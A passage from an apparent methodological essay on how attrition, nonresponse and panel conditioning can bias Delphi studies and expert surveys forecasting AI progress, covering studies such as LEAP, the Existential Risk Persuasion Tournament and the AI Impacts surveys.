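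Participants' explanations suggest that much of the dropout has ordinary causes. In *Beyond the canvas*, a 2026 Delphi study on identifying artistically gifted students, 111 of 120 participants completed the second round and 107 completed the third. Of the nine who left before the second round, five cited lack of time, three gave personal reasons and one was not interested. None cited disagreement, but people who think a study is misguided may say they lack time out of politeness, so these explanations are weak evidence about what the leavers believed.

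### Comparing leavers with stayers

A more direct test compares the first-round ratings of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth* reports such a test. Of the 150 people invited, 74 returned complete ratings of the proposed practice standards in the first round, and only 38 of those 74 (51 percent) returned complete surveys in the second. The researchers compared the two groups using t-tests, which check whether two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain, and found no significant difference.

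This result counts against the idea that dissenters always leave, especially because so many people dropped out. But the researchers were comparing many ratings at once, so they accepted only p-values below .001 to avoid false positives. With groups of 38 and 36 people, two averages have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to pass that threshold.

In a timelines study of the same size, if the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 20 years, the leavers' average could be 15 years later than the stayers' without the difference being statistically significant. If the study then published the stayers' average, its date would be about seven years earlier than the average for the full first-round panel.

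A t-test on averages also can't detect false consensus when dropout narrows the range of answers without moving the average. In the 12-expert example, the dissenters who left came from both ends of the range, so their leaving hardly changed the panel's typical date. To catch this, an organiser has to compare the spread of the two groups' answers as well as their averages.

Plots can show whether people who dropped out had answered differently from those who stayed. For *STrengthening the Reporting Of Pharmacogenetic Studies*, a guideline for reporting research on genes and drug response, the organisers averaged each participant's first-round scores. They plotted these averages separately for people who did and did not complete the second round, within each professional or patient group, and judged the plots by eye. A plot like this would reveal dropouts who had rated everything as less important.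 It could miss someone who scored half of the items high and the other half low, because their average would look ordinary. An organiser of a timelines study could avoid that problem by plotting each expert's year for a single milestone.

Researchers planning newer studies often promise a check of this kind. *Core outcome research measures in anal cancer (CORMAC)*, a study protocol, expects the spread of scores to shrink between rounds as the panel reaches consensus. The spread would also shrink if dissenters left. Each participant is given a number, so the researchers can identify those who leave and see whether their views differed.

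*Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, a protocol for a study on combining data from clinical trials, has the most thorough plan for checking the effect of dropout. The researchers intend to compare the full distributions of the leavers' and completers' answers. They will also repeat the selection of checklist items separately for people who answered the first round, people who answered the second, and people who answered both. If each group's answers lead to the same items, attrition can't have changed the result much, at least among people who answered at some point. The equivalent for a forecast would be to publish the median date for each of these groups.

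The same researchers invite people who missed the first round to join the second, hoping to reduce false consensus. This could bring back some dissenters, but they would see the group's median and interquartile range before giving their own answers, and the organisers would never learn what they thought beforehand.

Preventing attrition can also make bias harder to detect. Sinha and colleagues suggest sending the first questionnaire only to people who have already replied to a preliminary invitation. This would probably lower the attrition rate, but some sceptics might ignore the invitation instead of dropping out later, and the organisers would then have no first-round answers from them to compare. Their other suggestion, which has less of this problem, is to tell participants at the start that the study will overstate agreement if people leave because they feel outnumbered.

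### Delphi studies about AI

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) reports a Delphi study on what researchers who forecast AI should work on. Of the 32 experts invited, mostly with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, 15 took part. In the first round, they gave open-ended answers on matters such as which questions and methods forecasters should prioritise. The organisers condensed the replies into lists and sent them back for comments. In the second round, participants rated each entry from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. Twelve of the 15 completed this round, so the final ratings come from 80 percent of the participants and 37.5 percent of the people invited.

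The first round had no ratings, so nobody could compare early ratings from the three people who left with those from the 12 who stayed. In such a small group, the three missing people could still have made a difference. If the 12 who stayed gave a research question an average importance of 4 and the three who left would each have given it a 2, the average for all 15 would have been 3.6. That would have moved the question from above to below the average importance of all the questions, which was 3.83.

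Researchers at MIT led the larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They asked 272 experts to assess 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's ratings and other participants' anonymous explanations. All three rounds were completed by 214 experts, or 79 percent, and the other 58 missed at least one.

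The organisers made it fairly easy to stay by pre-filling each expert's earlier answers, so experts only had to change the ones they wanted to revise. Many experts also became co-authors of the paper, which may have given them another reason to finish.

Far more people never took part than dropped out later. The organisers recruited partly through a public self-nomination form, and they could track invitations for only two of their four channels. Through those two, they invited 826 people, of whom 163 (20 percent) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general.

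The paper does not compare the first-round answers of the 58 with those of the other 214. That comparison could matter for the ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, because the organisers used a fixed test of consensus. At least 90 percent of the answers had to lie within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to be at the median itself (the supplement says more than 50 percent). If only 88 of 100 experts are within one point of the median, the group fails the test. If three of the other 12 then leave, 88 of the remaining 97 are close enough, or 90.7 percent, and the group passes as long as the second condition holds.

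This may not have happened, because the organisers seem to have kept the leavers' earlier answers. They report between 34 and 163 experts for each risk, which matches how many of all 272 experts claimed expertise in the relevant areas. The organisers do not say in the methods section how they treated incomplete participation, so the match is only a clue. The data are public, so another researcher could try to check.

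The experts in this study also estimated how likely each risk was to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5 percent if organisations took no additional precautions. If that average left out a fifth of the experts, and those experts would have averaged 10 percent, the average for the full panel would be about 19 percent, which is noticeably lower but would not change the study's message.

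Neither study asked when AI would reach a milestone. Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected research priorities, and Saeri and colleagues collected judgments about risks within a fixed five-year period. The catastrophe estimates somewhat resemble answers to a fixed-years question because they give a probability by a set date, but they concern harm rather than capability. An expert could expect HLMI in 2029 and no catastrophe by 2030, or a catastrophe from much weaker systems. Recent forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive come mainly from ordinary surveys instead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count twelve major surveys of experts or the public between 2006 and 2020, including the one by Müller and Bostrom and the first in the AI Impacts series.

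### What the medical findings mean for AI forecasts

The medical studies show that a panel can lose half its members without an obvious difference between those who left and those who stayed. Dropout in an AI study therefore does not necessarily bias the result or move the forecast date earlier. The organiser can check by comparing the two groups, which requires only a record of who returned.

The Delphi studies give much less evidence about how large the bias would be in a survey of AI timelines. Ratings of an outcome's importance on a five-point scale can differ by at most four points, while two AI experts can give years that are a century apart, or one can say "never". A few departures can therefore change the average or the apparent range of opinion far more in a timelines survey. The median is less sensitive, but it can still jump, as it did in the hundred-expert panel.

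People may also leave for different reasons. A doctor who thinks her colleagues overrate one outcome still accepts that trials have to measure something, and she has a professional interest in the final list. An AI researcher who considers HLMI a confused idea has no such stake, and seeing a second-round median of 2045 is unlikely to change her mind. Someone who expects HLMI within three years may consider her time before then too valuable to spend on another questionnaire. The medical evidence doesn't show which of these people would be more likely to leave.

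A new Delphi study could measure the effect of dropout directly if it asked for dates, published every first-round answer, including "never", and listed which rounds each person completed. Readers could then calculate the median and the spread with and without the people who left. They would still know nothing about the experts who declined the first invitation. Those experts outnumbered the participants in both the 2020 study and the tracked part of the MIT-led one.

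## AI forecasting panels that question the same people again

Recent Delphi studies about AI did not ask when a milestone would arrive, so they can't show whether the people who dropped out had expected different dates from those who stayed. A survey that questions the same people again can show this if it asks for dates and keeps everyone's first answers. A 2019 survey did so for HLMI.

### Researchers questioned in 2016 and 2019

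Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, wrote to all 352 people who had answered the first AI Impacts survey. As far as they know, nobody had recontacted respondents for a forecast of AI progress before. They received 84 replies (24 percent). After exclusions, they could match 49 people's answers with their answers from about three years earlier, so the comparison covers 14 percent of the original group.

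The researchers also recruited a new sample by inviting all 2,652 authors who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2018. Of these, 524 (20 percent) replied, and 289 contributed to the forecast of human-level machine intelligence. The table gives the year in which each group's combined forecast reached 50 percent probability.

| Group | Answers from 2016 | Answers from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
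| Everyone who answered in 2016 | 2058 | – |
| The 49 who returned | 2062 | 2076 |
| New recruits | – | 2060 |

AI Impacts gives 2061 for the 2016 survey because it combined the answers differently. Zhang and colleagues took the median of each of the two numbers that define a gamma curve and drew one curve from those medians, rather than averaging everyone's curves.

In 2016, the 49 people who later returned gave a combined date for HLMI four years later than the full sample's. Those who did not return therefore probably expected HLMI somewhat sooner, which is the opposite of what we would see if sceptics dropped out first. But with only 49 people, a four-year difference could easily be due to chance. It could also come from the question format, since fixed-years questions produce later dates and a larger share of the 49 than of the full sample may have received them.

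The demographic data weakly fit the same pattern. Of the people who did not reply in 2019, 29 percent had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia, compared with 14 percent of those who did. Researchers who studied in Asia tended to give shorter timelines than those who studied in North America, in both 2016 and 2019, and the panel lost a disproportionate number of people from that group. But when Zhang and colleagues put all the traits into one regression, none significantly predicted who would reply. They also warn that the link between region and timelines in the 2019 data would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of traits they tested.

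Comparing the whole 2016 sample with the people who returned would give a shift of 18 years, from 2058 to 2076, but four of those years come from who returned and 14 from changed answers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by comparing the 49 people who returned with their own earlier forecasts, and their main tests found that even the 14-year change was not statistically significant. Separate tests for each question format gave p-values of 0.03 for the fixed-years group and 0.86 for the fixed-probabilities group. The first result is suggestive, but the usual threshold when running two tests is 0.025.

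In 2019, the returning researchers' date was also 16 years later than the new recruits' date. This gap is weak evidence about dropout, because the two groups answered different questions. The returning researchers saw the original HLMI definition, which covers every task. The new recruits saw a definition that only required machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The original definition is harder to meet, so we would expect later dates from anyone who received it.

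Forecasts of narrower milestones make a slightly fairer comparison, because the 2019 survey used new wording for both groups. Respondents estimated when a milestone would be achieved and made public, rather than when it would be feasible, as in 2016. A milestone can't be achieved before it is feasible, so the new wording should have produced later dates. Even so, the new recruits gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 milestones. The returning researchers who answered in the fixed-probabilities format gave later dates than they had before (p = 0.041). Returning researchers may therefore have been less inclined than new recruits to shorten their timelines, but the evidence is thin. Only 41 of them gave milestone forecasts, with fewer than ten pairs of answers per milestone, and a test across all the milestones found no significant change.

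### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. The institute's page *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The page lists 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, but the institute's full report lists 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI, and 89 superforecasters.

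The organisers sought experts by contacting university departments, company laboratories and organisations working on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. They chose the most qualified of several hundred volunteers. The expert group was unusual even before anyone dropped out, because about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.

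During the tournament, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out, leaving about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. The bounds given earlier for a panel's median place the superforecasters' original median between about the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the answers from those who stayed. The experts' original median has no such limits because more than half of them left.

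The difference in dropout rates makes it harder to compare the two groups. Superforecasters already forecast in their free time, but spending months on it was strange for most of the experts. The experts who finished may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will transform the world soon. Or the experts with the shortest timelines may have had the most demanding jobs and left first. The dropout rates don't show which happened, but the organisers could find out by comparing the early forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who finished.

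Some people also stayed in the tournament but put in less effort, which a count of finishers does not capture. Participants later described the tournament as a drag at times, and one wrote that he kept going because he had made a commitment and wanted the prize money. By the time experts and superforecasters were debating each other, they had been taking part for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post on the forum.

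In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence for what they already thought. Dropout could contribute to such a result, because if the members who leave are the ones who were starting to doubt their forecasts, the group's views will seem to have changed less than they did.

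One tournament question came close to asking for an AI timeline by asking how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by a given year that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The experts gave a probability of 45.5 percent by 2050, and the superforecasters 20.5 percent. At most 15 experts and 32 superforecasters answered, and only five of those experts specialised in AI. About 39 experts finished the tournament, so dropout can't be the only reason so few answered. The expert figure is therefore weak evidence about the views of the original 80 experts, and weaker evidence about those of experts in general.

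### How LEAP recruited its experts

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025 and surveys its members roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its methods and first three waves. The organisers looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, in four groups: computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. They drew up lists from sources such as citation counts, conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and the staff of think tanks.

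The first lists held 1,773 people. When too few responded, the organisers extended the lists to 4,013 people, 280 of whom completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues count 339 expert participants in total. Some of the other 59 may have come through referrals, since the organisers also invited 172 people recommended by other invitees.

About 7 percent of the people on the extended lists took part, so LEAP lost far more experts at this stage than it could later lose through dropout. The participation rate was about 11 percent among policy researchers and 8.5 percent among both computer scientists and economists, but only 3.5 percent among industry staff.

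The organisers have enough information about the invitees to compare them with the people who answered. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of the invitees and 28 percent of the respondents, while staff at leading AI labs made up 18 percent of the invitees and 8 percent of the respondents. If both groups expect faster progress than other experts do, the first imbalance would make the panel's forecasts too fast and the second would make them too slow. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both, along with traits such as age and experience, and their results hardly changed.

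LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey, and pays superforecasters half as much. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. The pay probably helps keep people on the panel, and it reduces the panel's dependence on people who enjoy the subject enough to answer unpaid.

### Who kept answering LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the number of people in each group who answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The wave 3 figures below are estimates, calculated by reducing the wave 2 counts by the percentages that Murphy and colleagues report.

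| Group | Answered at least one of waves 1–3 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 | 60 |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 57 | 54 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 | 59 |
| Policy researchers | 119 | 97 | 90 |
| All experts | 339 | 277 | 263 |
| Superforecasters | 60 | 58 | 56 |

The figure of 339 includes every expert who completed at least one of the first three surveys, so some may have joined in wave 2 or 3. It is not the number who answered wave 1.

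Murphy and colleagues write that expert completions fell by 23 percent between waves 1 and 2, but this does not fit the other figures. If 277 experts remained after a 23 percent fall, about 360 must have answered wave 1, which is more than the total who answered at least one of the three waves. Completions can have fallen by at most 62 experts, or 18 percent. Between waves 2 and 3, the losses in the four groups add up to about 5 percent, close to the 4 percent they give for experts as a whole.

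These figures compare totals and do not follow individuals. If 20 experts who answered wave 2 skip wave 3 and six who missed wave 2 come back, the total falls by only 14.

Industry staff were the least likely to answer wave 2 (75 percent of those who ever took part, compared with 88 percent of economists). They were also the least likely to join, so the panel under-represents them for two reasons. This may matter little for the median, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of the four groups. It would matter more if the industry staff who left disagreed with those who stayed.

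Because 277 of the 339 experts answered wave 2, the median for all 339 must lie between about the 39th and 61st percentiles of the answers received. On some questions that is a wide range. Wave 2 asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent, but a quarter of the experts said less than 30 percent and another quarter said more than 81 percent. The 62 experts who did not answer could in principle have moved that median a long way, but only if their answers leaned heavily to one side.

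Attrition is harder to track in the Forecasting Research Institute's summaries of later waves. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, about wave 4, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), about wave 9, both give the survey dates but not the number of respondents.

### The same people in waves 1 and 8

In April and May 2026, wave 8 repeated a question from wave 1 about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the same 264 experts and superforecasters, who completed both waves. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among these experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among these superforecasters. It rose by only 0.07 among the public.

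Because the comparison matches each person's answers, people leaving or joining the panel can't have produced the rise. But about 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one.

A matched comparison describes only the people who stayed. At most 399 experts and superforecasters answered wave 1, so at least 66 percent of them also completed wave 8. If the experts who left had averaged 7.5 in wave 1, the panel would have lost its more cautious members, and its later averages would be too high even if nobody had changed their mind. The institute could check this by publishing the wave 1 average for everyone who has since left.

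In the results for all respondents, experts gave a 32 percent chance in wave 1 that AI would reach at least level 9, and a 35 percent chance in wave 8. These results are not limited to people who answered both waves, so some of the difference may come from changes in who answered.

The repeated question was about the size of AI's impact in a fixed year, although the announcement of these results says that experts and superforecasters "update their AI timelines". Wave 8 also asked when AGI would arrive, but the announcement doesn't compare dates between waves, so it doesn't show how far the panel's expected dates have moved.

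### The effect of repeated questioning

Even if nobody left a panel, answering the surveys could make its members differ from other experts, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. An expert who completes twelve LEAP surveys a year, at 44 minutes each, spends almost nine hours on them. Members see background data and are asked to explain their forecasts. Since November 2025, they have also been able to read the rest of the panel's answers, much as in a Delphi study.

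Conditioning may improve the forecasts. An economist who has spent a year studying data on AI progress probably knows more about it than when she joined. But if this learning moves panel members' forecasts away from those of other economists, the panel no longer measures the opinion of economists in general.

The three LEAP groups provide weak evidence of such an effect. In the first three waves, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on a survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. The groups that spent more time later raised their average forecasts of AI's impact by more, with increases of 0.39, 0.20 and 0.07 levels respectively. But superforecasters may just revise more quickly when the news changes, and three groups are far too few to establish a pattern.

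To separate conditioning from attrition, organisers need the first answers of the people who left and a new sample of similar experts who have never taken part. Suppose a panel's mean forecast for a milestone in the first wave is 2045 overall and 2043 among the people who will stay. In the second wave, the mean is 2037 among those who stayed and 2041 in a new sample recruited in the same way.

The panel's published mean has moved eight years earlier. Attrition accounts for two of those years, because the people who stayed had already given dates two years earlier than the full panel's. Their own forecasts then moved another six years earlier. The new sample's mean is only four years earlier than the original panel's, which suggests that expert opinion in general moved by four years. The remaining two years are an estimate of conditioning, the effect of having been surveyed before. This estimate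 depends on the new sample resembling the original panel, and on the people who stayed reacting to the news like everyone else.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues included both returning researchers and new recruits, but its results can't be used to estimate conditioning, the effect of having answered the earlier survey. The returning researchers' forecasts moved 14 years later, while the new recruits' forecasts were only two years later than those of the full 2016 sample. Conditioning would then account for the remaining 12 years, which is implausibly large for a single questionnaire answered three years earlier. Much of the difference could be due to the easier definition given to the new recruits, or to chance. Zhang and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving the original definition to a random part of the new sample.

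### When a future vote of the panel decides the answer

The outcome of most LEAP questions does not depend on who belongs to the panel. For example, losing half of the experts would not affect whether an AI model reaches a certain score on a mathematics benchmark by 2030. But the institute will settle a few questions by asking the panel, so those outcomes can depend on who is still a member.

In wave 1, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. On average, experts answered 28 percent for slow and 23 percent for rapid.

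Murphy and colleagues originally reported the second figure as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that the experts had forecast a share of votes, which is not the same as a probability. Suppose Ines gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share a of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens, and a share b to do so if it does not. The share of votes she should expect is

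s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If an expert gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and expects 85 percent of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, her answer should be 25 percent. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23 percent would mean she gives rapid progress a 17 percent chance. But if she thinks the panel is slow to recognise rapid progress, and expects those shares to be 60 and 2 percent, the same answer would mean a 36 percent chance. The published figure could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what experts believe.

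A comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the panel, records the institute's correction. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but some panelists may have understood it differently when they answered. At least one superforecaster later said that he had given his own probability of rapid progress, and others may have done the same, so the reported average could mix predictions of what panelists will choose with personal probabilities of rapid progress.

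The institute used a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, and a vote gives the organisers a result against which to score the forecasts. The organisers also argued that the panel's collective judgment is more trustworthy than any one member's, and that the error did not greatly affect the report's results because several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. The critics accepted the need for questions that can be scored, but wanted the institute to ask for each expert's own probability as well, which would have shown directly what the experts believed about AI progress.

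A change in the panel's membership also changes the event that members are forecasting. Suppose that, given the state of AI in 2030, 60 percent of the industry staff in LEAP would choose "rapid" and 20 percent of the other experts would. If all 339 experts vote, "rapid" gets 29 percent. If half of the industry staff have left by then, it gets 25 percent, even though the state of AI is the same. To answer well in 2025, a forecaster would have had to predict who would still be on the panel as well as how AI would develop.

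The effect can be larger when a question depends on a majority, as LEAP's question about AGI does. If 52 of 100 panelists think AGI exists, the question resolves as yes. If five of those 52 leave before the survey, only 47 of the remaining 95 think so, and the question resolves as yes in a later survey or not at all. Since the question runs to 2100, people who have not yet joined the panel may decide the result.

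Attrition could also make the panel look more accurate than it is. If members who doubt rapid progress leave, the others will make most of the forecasts and cast most of the votes. They might agree with one another in 2030 because they share assumptions, and their forecasts of the vote would then score well even if outside experts thought the vote was wrong.

The problem may also affect questions that do not ask about a vote. In wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute used the slow and rapid scenarios as conditions. It asked, for example, how likely an AI catastrophe would be if progress were rapid. To score such forecasts, someone will have to decide which scenario came true.

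The institute could reduce the problem by fixing the list of voters in advance. It could ask everyone who answered wave 1 to vote in 2030, including people who had stopped taking the monthly surveys, since answering one short question takes much less effort. It could also give each expert group a fixed share of the vote. In the example with the industry staff, this would bring the result back to 29 percent, provided that those who stayed voted as those who left would have. If a separate group of judges who had made no forecasts voted instead, the result would no longer depend on LEAP's membership, but it would depend on whom the institute chose.

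## One-time surveys of AI researchers: who is invited and who answers

The organisers of a panel still have the earlier forecasts of members who leave, but the organisers of a one-time survey know only what is on public record about people who don't respond, such as their employers and publications. They can press some nonrespondents for an answer, compare nonrespondents' public records with those of respondents, or look for signs of self-selection in the answers. Organisers of AI surveys have tried all three.

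### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and 170 of them (31 percent) replied. By HLMI they meant a machine able to do most jobs as well as a typical person or better, an easier milestone than the AI Impacts version. The table shows how each group responded and the median year by which its respondents gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving.

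| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

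People who knew the organisers were more likely to answer. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had hosted the AGI conferences, where they announced the survey in advance. The AGI group received 20 percent of the invitations but supplied 42 percent of the answers, and its members expected HLMI sooner than the other groups did. The overall median is the same as theirs, while the other three medians are 8 to 10 years later. If each group counted in proportion to its invitations, the overall mean would move from 2081 to about 2087. (The means are much later than the medians because a few respondents named very distant years.)

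That correction adjusts only for differences between groups. Within each group, sceptics may still have been less likely to reply, as Müller and Bostrom feared. In their letter, they asked for answers "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", but they also said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The keynote speaker who refused to take part was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long argued that AI researchers promised too much.

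To find out what the silent people thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email. Three answered. The two most-cited authors gave even-odds dates that averaged 2025, which is 25 years before their group's median. The philosophy participant gave a date decades after that group's median. (It was either 2083 or 2103, because two figures in the paper conflict.)

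Müller and Bostrom found no evidence that nonrespondents expect HLMI later, but they admitted that three answers are too few for a confident judgment. The other 25 people ignored the original invitation, two reminders and a personal appeal, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's view was probably among them. The method is still good because it gets forecasts from people who had declined to give any.

### Response rates in the AI Impacts series

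| Survey | Publication venues | Replies | Response rate | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | above 15% | – |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 73% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 95% |
| 2024 | 6 | 2,052 | 10% | – |

AI Impacts says in its FAQ that the 2016 response rate was "somewhat higher" than the 2023 rate. The 2016 comparison of respondents with nonrespondents covered demographic traits but not opinions.

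For 2024, Portfolio reports that the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. They analysed only 1,580 of the replies, because the rest came from people they had invited by mistake. Some of the people who did not reply were presumably invited by mistake too, so the response rate is not simply 1,580 divided by 19,874, or 8 percent.

AI Impacts argues that 15 percent is respectable. It cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which suggests that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations can expect a response rate of about 10 percent, and a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was similar in size and got 4 percent. But a normal response rate doesn't make a sample representative. By Bethlehem's formula, the largest possible bias grows from 2.4 standard deviations at a 15 percent response rate to 3 at 10 percent. The actual bias in 2024 may be far below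 the limit, but the limit is slightly higher than in 2023.

### People who started and did not finish

Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents who finished rose from 73 percent in 2022 to 95 percent in 2023. According to AI Impacts, "finished" seems to mean only that someone saw the last question. If the people who dropped out in 2022 left before giving any dates, their absence might explain part of the 13-year jump in the HLMI forecast between the two surveys.

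The number of answers to each question suggests that they left later. In 2022, 461 of the 738 respondents (62 percent) contributed to the HLMI forecast, the same share as in 2023. For FAOL, the share was 27 percent in 2022 and 28 percent in 2023. But only 76 percent of respondents in 2022 answered a question about whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, compared with 97 percent in 2023. The organisers assigned the timing questions at random, and the two questionnaires were very similar, so most of the people who left in 2022 had probably already given their dates.

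In 2023, too few people quit the survey partway through to change the result much. Even if all of them had quit before the HLMI question and would have given a zero chance of HLMI by 2047, counting them would lower the average only from 50 to 47.5 percent. If the average rises by about one percentage point a year, as assumed earlier, it would then reach 50 percent two or three years after 2047.

More people left at the beginning. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 492 (15 percent) answered nothing. AI Impacts considers any bias from this group small, partly because they could see only the first three pages before the survey required an answer. But those pages may have included a request for dates. In the worst case, if all 492 would have said 0 percent or all would have said 100 percent, their answers could have shifted the average by 7.5 points.

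The largest group of nonrespondents, about 15,000 people with working email addresses, never opened the survey. Grace and colleagues used indirect checks to judge whether these people differ from the respondents.

### Comparing public records

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents from the 2023 survey. They used public information, and guessed where necessary, to record each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

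Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Since the overall response rate was 15 percent, about 10 percent of the industry researchers replied. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84 percent as likely. Grace and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate the gap for industry researchers.

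An imbalance between groups shifts the survey's date only if their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between most of these traits and people's answers about HLMI. The main exception for timing was that respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

This makes the published date slightly too late. About 39 percent of people in the regional HLMI comparison had studied in Asia. If they replied at 84 percent of the average rate, their true share would be about 46 percent. Restoring that share would move the average date earlier by 7 percent of 11 years, or a little under a year.

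The comparison could miss an effect of seniority because those tests used small samples. To test whether citations mattered, for example, the researchers divided about 230 people into four groups, and a difference of several years between groups that small could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The comparison also can't account for opinions that don't appear in public records.

### The vague invitation

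The organisers kept the 2023 invitation vague so that people's opinions would not affect whether they answered. Müller and Bostrom had revealed much more by mentioning a book on superintelligence.

However, the emails included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, which had been in the news. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients who looked into these details, or who already knew the survey, could work out its topic. AI Impacts reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates, which suggests that recognition had little effect. It also says that researchers who work on AI safety are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited.

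A vaguely worded invitation also can't attract people who object to forecasting, because they can tell from the stated topic, "the future of AI progress", that the survey will involve it. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people could make up about 10 percent of nonrespondents, but AI Impacts doubts that the share is so high and expects the effect to be small in any case.

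The arithmetic mostly supports this. If 85 percent of the people invited did not reply, and a tenth of those were objectors, the objectors make up 8.5 percent of everyone invited. If they would put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 20 percent on average, and the other nonrespondents think like the respondents, the average for everyone invited would be 47.5 percent instead of 50. The published date would then be two or three years too early. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the other nonrespondents, who make up more than three quarters of the people invited.

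### How much respondents had thought about HLMI

A survey about the future of AI may also attract people with a strong interest in the subject. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might well give early dates. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed, and 10.3 percent said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues conclude that people for whom the future of AI is an ideological issue can't have made up a large proportion of respondents.

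This limits how much a small group of enthusiasts could have distorted the result. Suppose the 7.6 percent gave HLMI an 80 percent chance by 2047 on average. For the overall average to be 50 percent, the other respondents must have averaged about 47.5 percent. Removing every enthusiast would therefore move the date back by only two or three years, and an unbiased sample would still include some of them.

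The check depends on which answers are counted. On the question about social impacts, "a great deal" meant that the topic had been a particular interest, and the next option down, "a lot", meant that the respondent had thought enough to have views of their own. The 10.3 percent excludes people who answered "a lot", though they might also be keen to share their views.

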